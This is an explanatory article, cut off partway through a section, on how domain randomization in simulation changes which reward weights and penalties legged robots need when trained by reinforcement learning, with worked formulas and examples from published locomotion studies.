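# How domain randomization changes which robot reward weights are needed

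## What are reward weights and domain randomization, and why are they tuned together?

A policy is a robot's learned controller, a neural network that maps what the robot senses to motor commands. Engineers who build walking robots now commonly train policies by reinforcement learning. The policy acts, a formula called the reward scores every step, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Most of this training happens in simulation, for reasons Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024) give in *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives*. The method needs an enormous number of trials, a legged robot falls during them, and there is no reliable way to return it to its starting pose. A simulator on a graphics processor, by contrast, can generate nearly a million steps of experience per second. Running the finished policy on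 the physical robot is called sim-to-real transfer.

Before training starts, engineers choose reward weights, which set how much each measured quantity counts in the score, and randomization ranges, which set how much the simulated physics varies between trials. The two interact because many reward terms exist to stop behaviour that works in the simulator but fails on the robot. Varying the physics can stop some of the same behaviour by making it fail in the simulator too.

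### The reward as a weighted sum

A recent example comes from Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SOLO*, whose humanoid robot walked a continuous 1.5 km outdoor route over stairs, slopes and grass with one depth camera on its chest. Fifty times a second the policy outputs target angles for 25 joints. During training the simulator then advances the physics, measures 21 quantities and adds them up:

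r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₂₁r₂₁ = Σ wᵢrᵢ

Each rᵢ is a reward term, and each wᵢ is its reward weight. Of the 21 terms, 18 are penalties, meaning they lower the total. The training algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of r over time. It discounts later rewards by one percent per step, so a reward ten seconds ahead counts less than a hundredth as much as an immediate one.

| Term | What it measures | Weight |
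|---|---|---|
| Velocity tracking | Closeness to the commanded walking velocity, from 0 to 1 | +3.0 |
| Turn tracking | Closeness to the commanded turning rate, from 0 to 1 | +5.0 |
| Foot air time | Length of steps with one foot down and one swinging, up to 0.4 s | +3.0 |
| Vertical speed | Squared up-and-down speed of the body | −0.25 |
| Roll and pitch rate | Squared rocking speed of the body | −0.05 |
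| Energy | Joint torque times joint speed | −0.001 |
| Joint acceleration | Squared, summed over joints | −0.00000025 |
| Action rate | Squared difference between successive motor commands | −0.01 |
| Joint limits | Distance past the permitted joint range | −2.0 |
| Hip posture | Distance of hip yaw and roll from the default pose | −0.15 |
| Waist and arm posture | Distance from the default pose | −0.15 |
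| Leg posture | Distance of hip pitch, knee and ankle from the default pose | −0.02 |
| Unwanted contact | Number of body parts other than the feet that touch something | −1.0 |
| Flight | Both feet off the ground | −3.0 |
| Waist tilt | Squared lean of the waist | −5.0 |
| Base tilt | Squared lean of the base | −1.0 |
| Termination | Waist or head hits the surroundings | −200 |
| Foot slip | Horizontal speed of a foot that is on the ground | −0.25 |
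| Foot force | Vertical force above a threshold of 500, capped | −0.01 |
| Stumble | Horizontal force on a foot exceeds the vertical force | −5.0 |
| Foothold edge | A foot rests across a height step of more than 5 cm | −5.0 |

The effect of a weight depends on the size of the quantity it multiplies. The weight on joint acceleration looks negligible, but if all 25 joints accelerate at 200 radians per second squared, the squares sum to a million and the penalty is 0.25. While the robot moves forward, a foot with a ledge under its toes incurs a penalty of 3.5 per step, which is more than the maximum reward of 3.0 for perfect velocity tracking. With these weights, the robot will give up some speed to place its feet well.

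Ha and colleagues report that no general rules exist for choosing the reward terms, and that an engineer usually tunes each weight by hand. The weights may not need to be precise, though. Zhang, Klemm and colleagues (2026), in *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding*, set their penalty weights to powers of ten and kept each penalty's contribution one or two orders of magnitude below the task rewards. They trained both a four-legged and a two-legged robot without extensive tuning. The reward sometimes includes more than the weighted list, as in the work of Sun and colleagues, who add a separate score for resemblance to recorded clips of walking and turning.

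### Domain randomization

Domain randomization means drawing the simulator's parameters from a distribution during training instead of fixing them. The interval a parameter is drawn from is its randomization range. *Isaac Lab* (Mittal, Roth and colleagues, 2025), which describes the simulation framework behind SOLO, recommends this because quantities such as friction and mass are hard to measure accurately and can change over time on the real robot. These are the main ranges that Sun and colleagues used.

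| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Static friction | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| Sliding friction | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Bounciness of contacts | 0 to 0.005 |
| Mass added to or taken from the waist | −3 to +3 kg |
| Shift of the waist's centre of mass | −5 to +1 cm forward, ±3 cm sideways, ±5 cm vertically |
| Stiffness and damping of the joint controllers | 0.7 to 1.3 times nominal |
| Pushes | Every 10 to 15 s, changing velocity by up to 1 m/s along each horizontal axis |
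| Joint position readings | Error of up to 0.01 rad |
| Joint speed readings | Error of up to 1.5 rad/s |
| Delay of the depth image | 0 to 3 frames |

They also corrupt the depth images with noise, blur and missing pixels, and they train on 17 kinds of terrain, including stairs, gaps and stepping stones. Their list of randomized parameters doesn't include the delay between the policy's command and the motor's response, which other teams do vary. "Trained with domain randomization" can therefore describe quite different training conditions, so anyone claiming that randomization made a penalty unnecessary has to say which parameter was randomized.

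Projects also differ in when they draw the random values. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, taught a robot arm to push a puck while varying 95 parameters. They drew masses and damping once per episode (one trial from start to reset), while sensor noise and the time between commands changed at every step. *Whole-Body Dexterity* (2026) draws friction and the mass of the objects the robot handles only once, at the start of the whole training run. A single draw for each simulated robot still covers the range because training runs many of them in parallel, over 16,000 in SOLO's first stage. The robot-training toolkit mjlab doesn't offer per-step draws, but its *Events* documentation page lists draws at startup, at each reset, and at intervals within an episode, which suit pushes to the robot.

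How often the randomized values change affects the policy's behaviour. If friction stays constant for an episode, a policy with some memory can estimate it from its last few movements and adapt. The policy cannot adapt this way to noise that changes at every step, so it has to tolerate that noise.

Peng and colleagues write the goal of training as an average over simulators. For a weighted reward it reads:

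maximize over policies: E over μ ~ ρ of [ expected sum over time of Σ wᵢrᵢ ]

Here μ is one complete set of physical parameters, drawn from the distribution ρ. The policy maximizes an expression that contains both the weights w and ρ, so widening ρ changes the problem even if w stays the same. Weights that produced a brisk, smooth walk at one friction value may produce different behavior when friction varies.

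### Four jobs of a penalty

Whether domain randomization can replace a penalty depends on why the penalty was added. Published reward tables rarely give the reason for each term, and the usual headings ("task", "regularization", "style") only partly indicate it.

Some penalties block simulator exploits, which are behaviours that earn reward only because of an error or quirk in the simulated physics. Peng and colleagues randomized their simulator partly because learned policies tend to find such quirks. Zhang and colleagues, who are unusually explicit about using penalties to block exploits, list three under the heading "simulation fidelity". These penalize joints close to their limits of position, speed or torque, where the simulation can become unrealistic. The position penalty starts at 95 percent of the limit and has a weight of −1000, compared with −0.01 for the penalty on abrupt changes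 of command.

Other penalties discourage real-world problems that the simulator does not model. Heat is the clearest example. Müller, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *Olaf*, built a walking version of the Disney snowman, with a heavy head on small neck motors. Without a temperature penalty, one neck motor reached 100 °C within 40 seconds and they stopped the test. With the penalty, and a simple heat model added to the simulator, the same motor averaged 77 °C at the end of an hour. Another penalty, on sudden changes in the feet's vertical speed, made the robot 13.5 decibels quieter. Varying friction or mass would not have replaced either penalty, because without them a hot motor or a loud footstep would not lower the reward in any of the simulated worlds.

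*From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (Ségas, Opra and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing that point directly. The baseline policy for a four-legged robot trained with a random payload of 0 to 5 kg and with penalties on joint power and on uneven power between joints. Carrying 5 kg, the real robot overheated and shut down after 19 minutes. With the same randomization and a penalty on the temperatures its gait would eventually produce, it walked for 174 minutes, until the battery ran out. Each result comes from a single run, but the baseline had the advantage of a room 4 °C cooler. The team could then delete three older terms, the two on power and one on body height. The better penalty made these terms redundant, since the randomization had not changed.

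A third reason is the designer's taste in how the robot looks. SOLO's posture terms hold the arms and waist near a default pose, though many other arm positions would presumably also get the robot up the stairs. *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025) penalizes an overly wide stance and rewards distinct steps over shuffling. A designer has to encode such preferences in a weight or a set of recorded motions, because random friction contains no information about them.

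The remaining job is to guide exploration, which means helping training find good behaviour at all. Zhang and colleagues give a small reward for moving roughly towards the goal, and they end the episode with a penalty if the robot covers less than half a metre in five seconds while still far away. Penalties can also hinder exploration. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, warn that large penalties early in training can prevent a gait from forming, so they phase in their penalties for energy use and hard footfalls. *GeCCo* (2025), on a general controller for legged robots, similarly starts its penalties for wrong foot contacts at zero and raises them as the terrain gets harder. Wider randomization ranges may well increase the need for such guidance, because they make early training harder.

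Of these jobs, only blocking exploits is an obvious candidate for removal when the physics varies, and even it may still be needed. Zhang and colleagues kept their fidelity penalties while randomizing payload, friction and motor delay, none of which addresses simulator errors near a joint limit. How varying the physics removes the reward for an exploit needs a separate argument.

The main practical difficulty is that one reward term often serves several purposes. The action-rate penalty, for example, discourages rapidly alternating commands, which a simulated motor may follow perfectly but a real one may turn into shaking. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports behavior like this. A policy trained without randomization survived 95 percent of its simulated runs, about the same as the randomized versions, although it was also tested without randomization. On the physical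 bicycle, it vibrated strongly and fell at once. Randomization evidently prevented some of the shaking that a smoothness penalty might otherwise prevent. But jerky commands plausibly also wear out gearboxes, make noise and look bad. An engineer who deletes the penalty because the robot no longer shakes may run into those problems later, and a short trial would not reveal the wear.

### Conservative policies and conservative weights

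Robotics papers use "conservative" for two things that need separate names. A conservative policy gives up speed or precision to stay safe across all the conditions it was trained on. It results from training and can appear even when no reward weight has changed. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, explains that training across widely different dynamics can favour actions that are safe over the whole range, so the robot behaves cautiously even when its own dynamics are ordinary.

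*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) reports how the width of the randomization ranges affected a humanoid's error in forward speed. The error was 0.35 m/s with narrow ranges, 0.20 m/s with the reference ranges and 0.27 m/s with wider ones. The paper attributes the higher error with wider ranges to conservative behaviour. More randomization can therefore improve or reduce accuracy, depending on how wide the ranges already are.

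Designers can choose conservative weights, which penalize torque, speed or abrupt commands more heavily or give a smaller reward for keeping up with the command. These weights can slow a robot even when randomization stays the same. With the final weight Ségas and colleagues used for their temperature penalty, velocity errors on stairs were 18 to 19 percent higher than the baseline, or about 0.02 to 0.03 m/s. They accepted the larger errors in exchange for cooler motors.

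A robot slowed by its randomization ranges is hard to tell apart from one slowed by its reward weights, but the remedies differ. If the ranges are the cause, the engineer can narrow them, or keep them and lower some penalties so that the policy has more freedom to act. If the weights are the cause, narrowing the ranges sacrifices robustness without fixing the problem. The engineer also can't tell from a description such as "randomization made the robot conservative" whether to raise or lower the weights. A robot that hardly moves may need lighter penalties, while one that braces with excessive force against every possible floor may need heavier ones.

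Short reward lists also don't show how randomization affects the weights. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter train with only four reward terms, but they credit a carefully fitted simulator and do not randomize the robot's dynamics. Isolating the effect of randomization requires holding the task fixed, widening the randomization ranges, and checking which weights can fall, which must stay the same, and which must rise.

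## How does randomization remove the payoff of a simulator exploit?

Let J(π, μ) be the expected score of a policy π in the simulator with parameters μ. Randomized training maximizes J(π), the average of J(π, μ) over all draws of μ. An exploit that works in only some simulators raises J(π) in proportion to how often those simulators are drawn, and its failures in the others lower J(π).

### When an exploit stops paying

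Suppose an exploit scores g more than the intended behaviour in a share p of the draws, and c less in the rest. Suppose it also incurs D more units of some penalty, such as foot slip, in every draw. If the penalty has weight w, the expected advantage of the exploit is

p g − (1 − p) c − w D

and the smallest weight that deters it is

w = max(0, (p g − (1 − p) c) / D)

With g = 0.5, c = 0.2 and D = 2:

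| Share of draws where the exploit works (p) | Expected advantage before the penalty | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effective randomization) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 0.2 | −0.06 | 0 |

The penalty becomes unnecessary once p falls to c/(g + c), which is about 0.29 here. If the exploit merely stops working in the other draws (c = 0), the weight needed at p = 0.2 is still 0.05, and it reaches zero only when p does. Randomization should therefore be better at removing exploits that make the robot fall when they fail than exploits that fail harmlessly.

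The formula uses the probability p that the exploit works, not the width of the randomization range, and widening the range can raise or lower p. Suppose the exploit needs a friction coefficient above 0.7, and training draws friction uniformly from 0.6 to 1.0. Then p is 0.75 and the weight needed is about 0.16. Extending the range down to 0.2 lowers the weight to 0.03, while extending it up to 1.4 instead, which gives a range of the same width, raises the weight to 0.21. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, similarly notes that including a parameter's true value in the range does little good if the distribution puts almost no probability near it.

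In a perfectly repeatable simulator, a drone-racing policy can win by memorizing a sequence of commands and replaying it without reacting to its sensors. To prevent this, *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied thrust, torque, drag and inertia by 10 percent either way and mass by 5 percent. It also delayed commands by up to 40 milliseconds and shifted the starting position by up to half a metre along the ground. A memorized sequence would rarely suit the conditions of a given run, so p is presumably close to zero and the reward needs no term against memorization.

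### Randomization as an effort penalty

The formula treats an exploit as all or nothing, but a policy can also rely on the simulator to a greater or lesser degree, for instance by giving commands as large as a perfectly predictable motor would justify. A problem with a single step shows what randomization does then. Let x be an error, such as the lean of the body, and u the correction that the policy commands. The motor delivers (1 + s e)u, where e is random with mean zero and variance one, and s sets the amount of variation. The policy has to choose u before e is revealed, and it minimizes the expected value of

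(x + (1 + s e)u)² + r u²

where r is the weight of an effort penalty. Expanding the square gives (x + u)² + 2 s e u(x + u) + s² e² u² + r u². The term with a single e averages to zero, and e² averages to one. The expected cost is therefore

(x + u)² + (s² + r) u²

and setting its derivative to zero gives

u = −x / (1 + s² + r)

The variation in motor strength, s, and the effort weight, r, affect the expected objective only through the sum s² + r. With s = 0.5 and no effort penalty, the best command is −0.8x, the same as with a perfectly predictable motor and r = 0.25. The expected objective is also the same for every possible u, so the two problems are identical. An engineer who already has r = 0.25 and adds s = 0.5 gets −0.67x, and can restore the earlier command by deleting the effort penalty.

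Getting this far takes a lot of variation. A uniform range of plus or minus h has variance h²/3, so s = 0.5 requires motor strength to vary by 87 percent in either direction. The drone's 10 percent variation is equivalent to an effort weight of only about 0.003. SOLO's 30 percent variation on the joint controllers would be equivalent to 0.03, if its draws are uniform and stiffness is a fair stand-in for motor strength. So in a one-step problem, ordinary ranges replace only a light effort penalty.

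The effort penalty and the randomization also have different effects when the rest of the reward changes. If the designer doubles the weight on the error, the command under r = 0.25 grows from −0.8x to −0.89x because effort now matters less by comparison. The command under s = 0.5 stays at −0.8x because the randomization acts through the error, so its effect on the reward doubles too.

A similar argument holds approximately for other parameters. If a parameter varies a little around its nominal value μ₀, with variance σ², then

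E of J(π, μ) ≈ J(π, μ₀) + ½ σ² J″(π, μ₀)

where J″ is the second derivative of the score with respect to that parameter. A policy that depends on one exact value has a score that peaks sharply there, so J″ is large and negative and randomization lowers the average. In effect, training charges the policy for its sensitivity to the parameter, although the reward has no such term. An exploit that works equally well at every value has a J″ near zero and loses nothing.

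### From one step to many

A walking robot corrects itself many times a second, and each correction affects the next. Control theory has solved a simplified version of this, the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), where the next state depends linearly on the current state and command and the cost is quadratic in both. Gravell, Mohajerin Esfahani and Summers (2019), in *Learning Robust Controllers for Linear Quadratic Systems with Multiplicative Noise*, add fresh random variation at every step, both to the dynamics and to the effect of the commands. The best policy is still a fixed linear response, u = Kx, with

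K = −(R + BᵀPB + Σ βⱼBⱼᵀPBⱼ)⁻¹ BᵀPA

A and B describe how the state evolves and how commands affect it, R holds the effort weights, and P measures the future cost of being in a given state. Each βⱼ is the variance of one random change to the effect of the commands, and Bⱼ is the pattern of that change. The sum of these terms is added to R, just as s² was added to r. If only the effect of the commands varies, the equivalence is still exact, so an engineer could remove the noise, add the sum to R, and get the same controller.

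The effort weight that matches a given variance does change, because P multiplies the variance. Suppose an error xₜ persists from step to step unless the policy corrects it, so that xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + (1 + s eₜ)uₜ, with a cost of x² per step. For s = 0.5 the best response is again −0.8x, but the matching effort weight is 0.31 instead of 0.25. If the error would double at every step without correction, the matching weight is 1.25. The same variation in motor strength therefore replaces a heavier effort penalty on a robot that falls over quickly.

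Too much randomization of this kind can also make the problem unsolvable, whereas a very large effort weight only makes the controller sluggish. Gravell and colleagues note that the variances generally have bounds beyond which no controller keeps the expected cost finite. In the doubling example, the bound is s = 0.58.

Varying the dynamics themselves has the opposite effect and makes the commands larger, because in the equation for P that variance adds to the error penalty instead of the effort penalty. With an effort weight of 1 and an error that persists from step to step, the best response is −0.62x. If the fraction of the error that persists varies randomly with variance 0.25, the best response grows to −0.69x. So randomization acts as an effort penalty when it varies motor strength, but it may not when it varies other parameters.

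Most robot training draws the parameters once per episode, whereas Gravell and colleagues redraw them at every step. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization*, point out that redrawing gives robustness mainly in an average sense and does not represent a robot that is consistently off in one direction. They study fixed draws instead. Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie (2026), in *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems*, show that with fixed draws each sampled system has its own P, and the shared controller has to balance all of them, with more weight on systems whose state strays further. The effect of randomization therefore no longer reduces to a single term added to R.

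The effect persists but is weaker, at least in the simplest case, when the motor's strength is fixed for a whole episode. Suppose the strength is either 0.5 or 1.5 times nominal, with equal probability, and the error again persists until corrected. The best response is then about −0.88x, which matches an effort weight of about 0.15, half the value for a motor redrawn at every step. The weight is lower because a motor that stays weak for the whole episode recovers slowly from each error, which favours stronger commands.

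Randomizing more widely can also worsen performance on the real system. In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) derive an upper bound on a randomized controller's extra control cost on that system, with one term proportional to the variance of the training distribution. To reduce this term, they sample from the region that measurements of the system have not yet ruled out, which shrinks as data accumulate. Randomization then eventually becomes as efficient as designing the controller for the best estimate alone. The bound applies only to narrow distributions, which limits its relevance because some robotics teams randomize widely.

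### Bias from too few simulators

The calculations so far average over the whole distribution, but training sees only a sample of it. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting error simulation optimization bias. If Ĵₙ(π) is the average score of a policy over n sampled simulators, the bias is

E[max over π of Ĵₙ(π)] − max over π of J(π) ≥ 0

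The left-hand term is the winning policy's score on the sample it was trained on, averaged over all the samples that training might have drawn. The right-hand term is the best score any policy achieves over the full distribution. The left-hand term cannot be smaller than the right-hand term, because the optimizer picks the winning policy partly for how well it happens to fit the sample.

Muratore and colleagues also prove that the bias never grows, on average, as training adds simulators. An average over n + 1 simulators equals the average of n + 1 smaller averages, each leaving out one simulator. The same policy must be used for the full set, but a different policy could be best for each smaller set. The apparent optimum on the full set is therefore no higher, on average, than on a smaller one.

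The exploit from the first example shows what this means for penalties. At p = 0.2 it loses 0.06 on average over the whole distribution, so no penalty should be necessary. But a small sample can happen to favour it:

| Simulators sampled | Average apparent gain from optimizing on the sample | Chance that the exploit looks profitable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.042 | 49% |
| 10 | 0.014 | 32% |
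| 100 | 0.0002 | 2% |

The true gain is zero, so the middle column is the bias, which falls steadily as the number of simulators grows. The chance of adopting the exploit does not fall steadily, because one favourable simulator outweighs two unfavourable ones. A sample of three is therefore more likely to mislead than a sample of one, and randomizing over a handful of simulators may leave the designer needing the same penalty as before.

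Muratore and colleagues illustrate the bias with a person in a catapult on either Mars or Venus, who has to set the spring so that the flight stays low without knowing which planet it is. After 30 samples, the bias was still 0.91 metres of height. They then built a training method that keeps adding simulators until a statistical estimate of the remaining loss falls below a chosen threshold. They tested it on two real machines, one that balances a ball on a plate and one that balances a pole on a cart. Policies trained on a single simulator solved both tasks in simulation but failed on the hardware in 38 of 40 trials with the ball and all 10 with the pole, while the randomized policies mostly transferred.

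The comparison included a third method, EPOpt, which concentrates training on the sampled simulators where the policy does worst. It gave up some performance under normal conditions to do better in hard ones such as low friction. Such an objective deters exploits sooner than a plain average does. In the extreme case, where only the worst simulator counts, it deters an exploit without any penalty if the exploit scores below the intended behaviour in even one simulator, provided the intended behaviour scores about the same in all of them.

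Sample size is probably a minor problem in current locomotion work. Fujinami and colleagues' policy-gradient paper gives a bound on the gap between a controller's sample average and its true average, which shrinks inversely with the square root of the number of systems. Going from 30 simulators to the 16,000 parallel robots in SOLO's first stage would reduce the bound by a factor of about 23. A larger sample would not correct errors in the distribution itself.

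### Errors that every draw shares

If an exploit works in every simulator, p equals 1 and the weight needed is the same as without randomization. This happens whenever the simulator has a flaw that none of the varied parameters affects. For instance, a contact model that lets a foot gain energy from vibration may do so at every friction value, in which case randomizing friction does not reduce the payoff.

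A badly placed range has the same effect. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) explains that if the friction range is too high, the policy learns to rely on grip that the real floor does not provide. This problem does not show up in the simulated score, because the policy walks well in every simulator used in training. Lee therefore limits the expected benefit of randomization to real systems within or near the trained variations. He adds that implausible combinations of parameters can teach a policy the wrong behavior.

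Even very accurate simulators can share an error that matters. *SPiDR* (2025), a paper on safe transfer, constructs an example in which every simulator is arbitrarily close to reality. The best policy under randomization always takes the same high-reward action, whatever the training distribution, and that action breaks a fixed safety limit in the real environment. The only safe action earns less reward, so a designer would have to add a penalty or a stricter limit to the objective to make the policy choose it.

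The problem also occurs on real hardware. Muratore and colleagues found that every policy, randomized or not, lost more performance when transferred to the real cart and pole than when transferred to the real ball balancer. They suspect the cause is the contact between the cart's worn plastic gear and its track, which their simulator did not model. Their estimate of how well a policy will transfer assumes that the training distribution covers the real machine, and they acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this.

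### Costs that the simulator leaves out

Varying the physics could not have prevented Olaf's neck motor from overheating, or the cart wheel from breaking in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies* (Xu and Tran, 2026). In simulation, the trained policy swung a pendulum upright by driving a cart back and forth. On the real cart, the command jumped from −6.5 to +9.1 volts within 0.02 seconds, the cart slipped, and a plastic wheel broke about two seconds into the test. Simulated wheels could not break, so violent switching carried no penalty in any version of the simulator.

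The reward included an effort penalty of 0.01 times the squared voltage. At the full 10 volts, the penalty was 1 per step, compared with 10 for a pendulum hanging straight down, so using full voltage reduced the reward relatively little. The penalty also depended only on the size of the voltage, not on how suddenly it changed.

Xu and Tran then added a filter that smooths the commands, both in training and on the real cart, and tried several amounts of randomization with it. The only policy that succeeded in their lab tests was trained with three motor parameters varied by up to 5 percent. The policy trained with the filter but no randomization never brought the real pendulum near upright, and varying more parameters by up to 10 percent also failed. The filter seems to have dealt with the switching, and the narrow randomization seems to have dealt with errors in the motor model, although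 Xu and Tran did not test randomization on the hardware without the filter.

### Policies that identify the draw

The deterrence formula assumes that a policy behaves the same way in every draw. A policy with memory, or one that receives estimates of the physical parameters, may detect which draw it is in and use the exploit only in draws where it works. It then avoids the loss c, and a penalty has to cancel the full gain g in those draws. The weight needed is g/D, or 0.25 in the running example, however small p is, so randomization does not reduce it.

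A policy usually needs some trial and error to recognize whether the exploit works, which restores part of the deterrent. Suppose it tries the exploit for the first tenth of each episode and stops if it fails. At p = 0.2, the expected gain is 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.084. The policy incurs the full penalty in a fifth of the episodes and a tenth of it in the others, for an average of 0.56 units. The penalty weight needed is therefore 0.084/0.56 = 0.15, whereas a policy without memory needed none.

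*Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how little memory this can take. Its example has two possible systems, xₜ₊₁ = axₜ + uₜ, with a equal to 1.1 or −1.1. Without correction, the state grows in both systems, and in the second it also changes sign at every step. No fixed response to the current state stabilizes both, since a correction that helps one makes the other worse. The response uₜ = −0.21xₜ₋₁, which uses only the previous state, stabilizes both. Without correction, either system multiplies the state by 1.21 over two steps, so a command based on the previous state pushes the right way in each. In a harder test, with ten pendulums whose masses and lengths ranged between 0.5 and 5, the controller needed the five most recent states before its control cost fell substantially.

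Designers often want this ability, and OpenAI's automatic domain randomization, a 2019 method that adjusts the ranges during training, relied on a policy with memory to get it. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) models randomization as a task in which the policy faces one of many simulators without being told which. The best such policy loses some reward in the real environment compared with a policy designed for it, but under certain conditions on the set of simulators, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero as episodes get longer.

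An exploit that survives this way may still be harmless. If the policy can tell that the real robot differs from the simulators where the exploit works, it will not use the exploit. The danger is that the real robot resembles those simulators in the features the policy uses to identify them, but the exploit does harm there. *Physical AI* reports that, among policies trained on both simulated and real data, the best ones can distinguish simulated inputs from real ones, which helps them apply the right dynamics to each. A policy trained only in simulation gets no practice at telling the two apart.

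Some training methods deliberately avoid optimizing a single policy for average reward across simulators. *Distilled Domain Randomization* (Brosseit, Hahner and colleagues, 2021) trains a set of teacher policies, each in a single simulator, and then trains one student to imitate them all. For each teacher, the exploit either always works or never does, so randomization does not deter it at that stage. If a fifth of the simulators reward the exploit, about a fifth of the teachers may learn it, and the student will imitate them in those simulators to the extent that it can distinguish those simulators from the others. The student's average score could still look good. Measuring the exploit separately in each simulator, for example by plotting foot slip against friction, would reveal it.

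## When has varied terrain replaced a reward term?

The clearest case of randomized terrain replacing a reward term concerns how high a robot lifts its feet. On a perfectly flat simulated floor, a foot needs only a few millimetres of clearance to swing forward. Lifting it higher brings no benefit and takes more torque and joint movement, which most rewards penalize. A robot trained there tends to skim its feet along the floor, and on real ground it trips over cables and raised paving stones.

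### Paying for foot clearance

One remedy is to pay the robot for foot clearance. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, did this for ANYmal, a four-legged robot that walked through mud, snow and rubble without using cameras. Their term is

r = (swinging feet that are higher than the ground around them) / (all swinging feet)

The simulator checks the ground height at nine points on a circle of 10 cm radius around each foot. The reward term ranges from 0 to 1 and has a weight of 0.01, a fifth of the weight on moving in the commanded direction.

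On flat ground the foot-clearance term is easy to satisfy, because a foot raised one millimetre is already higher than its surroundings. The term matters near a step, where the foot has to rise above the edge before reaching it. Lee and colleagues used it while training on hills, steps of up to 30 cm and stairs of up to 20 cm, so they did not treat varied terrain as a substitute for it. They also built foot lifting into the controller, where a fixed formula raises and lowers each foot and the policy adjusts the result.

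Lee and colleagues' robot raised its front feet about 13 cm on flat ground, and as much as 22.5 cm after a foot had caught on a step. The clearance reward, the built-in lifting motion and the terrain could all have contributed to these heights. The team ran ablations on the policy's memory, the two-stage training method and the terrain curriculum, but not on the clearance reward, so how much it contributed is unknown.

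The deterrence formula from the previous section suggests that varied terrain should replace a clearance reward well. Suppose that skimming the floor saves effort worth 0.02 in reward when it works, and that a trip carries a penalty of 1. The clearance reward becomes unnecessary once skimming works in no more than 1/1.02, or about 98 percent, of the simulated cases. An obstacle that trips a skimming robot one time in fifty is enough, because the penalty for a trip is fifty times what a low step saves.

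### Uneven ground in place of two rewards

In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) deliberately used varied terrain in place of a reward term. RMA, short for Rapid Motor Adaptation, is a training method they tested on the A1, a 12 kg four-legged robot. Its policy trains on randomly bumpy ground and receives a compressed description of the friction, payload and other conditions. On the real robot, a second network estimates that description from the last half second of movement.

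Kumar and colleagues say the uneven ground replaces two kinds of reward that Hwangbo and colleagues used in 2019, one for foot clearance and one for withstanding pushes. The 2019 controller had walked only on flat ground in a laboratory. The link to pushes is less obvious than the link to clearance, but a foot that lands early on a bump jolts the body, which presumably gives the policy similar practice at recovering its balance.

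They kept ten terms:

| Term | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | Forward speed, counted up to 0.35 m/s | +20 |
| Sideways movement and turning | Squared sideways speed plus squared turning rate | −21 |
| Work | Joint torque times the change in joint angle | −0.002 |
| Ground impact | Squared change in the forces on the feet | −0.02 |
| Smoothness | Squared change in joint torques | −0.001 |
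| Action magnitude | Squared size of the motor commands | −0.07 |
| Joint speed | Squared speed of the joints | −0.002 |
| Orientation | Squared roll and pitch of the body | −1.5 |
| Vertical speed | Squared up-and-down speed of the body | −2.0 |
| Foot slip | Squared speed of feet that are on the ground | −0.8 |

None of these reward terms includes foot height. Several of them favour low steps because they penalise work and joint speed, which lifting a leg requires. The bumps in the terrain therefore had to outweigh those penalties as well as replace the missing foot-height reward.

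The substitution was also narrow, since the penalties on slipping, hard footfalls and abrupt torque changes all stayed. Kumar and colleagues found the work and impact terms critical for a realistic gait in simulation. Bumpy ground encourages a robot to lift its feet, but the robot can still clear a bump with an ugly or wasteful step. With the penalties at full strength from the start, the robot learned to stay in place, so the team had to phase them in.

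In RMA's real-world trials, the robot never failed on sand, mud, hiking trails or tall grass. It got down a flight of trail stairs in 70 percent of trials, although training had included no stairs. These results show that a robot can walk well without a clearance reward, but they cannot show how much of that is due to the terrain, because they describe the whole system, including the network that estimates the conditions. The claim that varied terrain replaced the reward rests on the designers' own account.

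### Stairs without a stair reward

A more controlled test comes from Siekmann, Green and colleagues (2021), in *Blind Bipedal Stair Traversal via Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Cassie, a two-legged robot of roughly human scale, to climb and descend stairs without cameras or any map of the ground. They took a training setup that already worked on nearly flat ground and added staircases to the simulator:

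| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Height of each step | 10 to 21 cm |
| Depth of each step | 24 to 30 cm |
| Variation between steps of one staircase | ±1 cm in height and depth |
| Number of steps | 1 to 8 |
| Starting position | On top of the stairs, or up to 10 m in front of them |
| Tilt of the ground | Up to 0.03 rad (1.7 degrees) in any direction |

Because the steps within a staircase vary, the policy cannot infer the staircase's exact dimensions from the first step and rely on them for the rest. Training used the full range of stairs from the start, without a curriculum.

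The reward did not change. It starts at 1 for every time step and subtracts ten weighted penalties. Four of them, weighted 0.14 each, set the walking rhythm by penalizing force on a foot that should be in the air according to a clock, and movement of a foot that should be on the ground. Errors in body orientation and forward speed also have weights of 0.14 each, and errors in sideways speed have a weight of 0.078. Abrupt changes in commands, joint torque, and pelvis shaking are weighted 0.028 each. The reward therefore specifies when the robot should lift a foot, but not how high.

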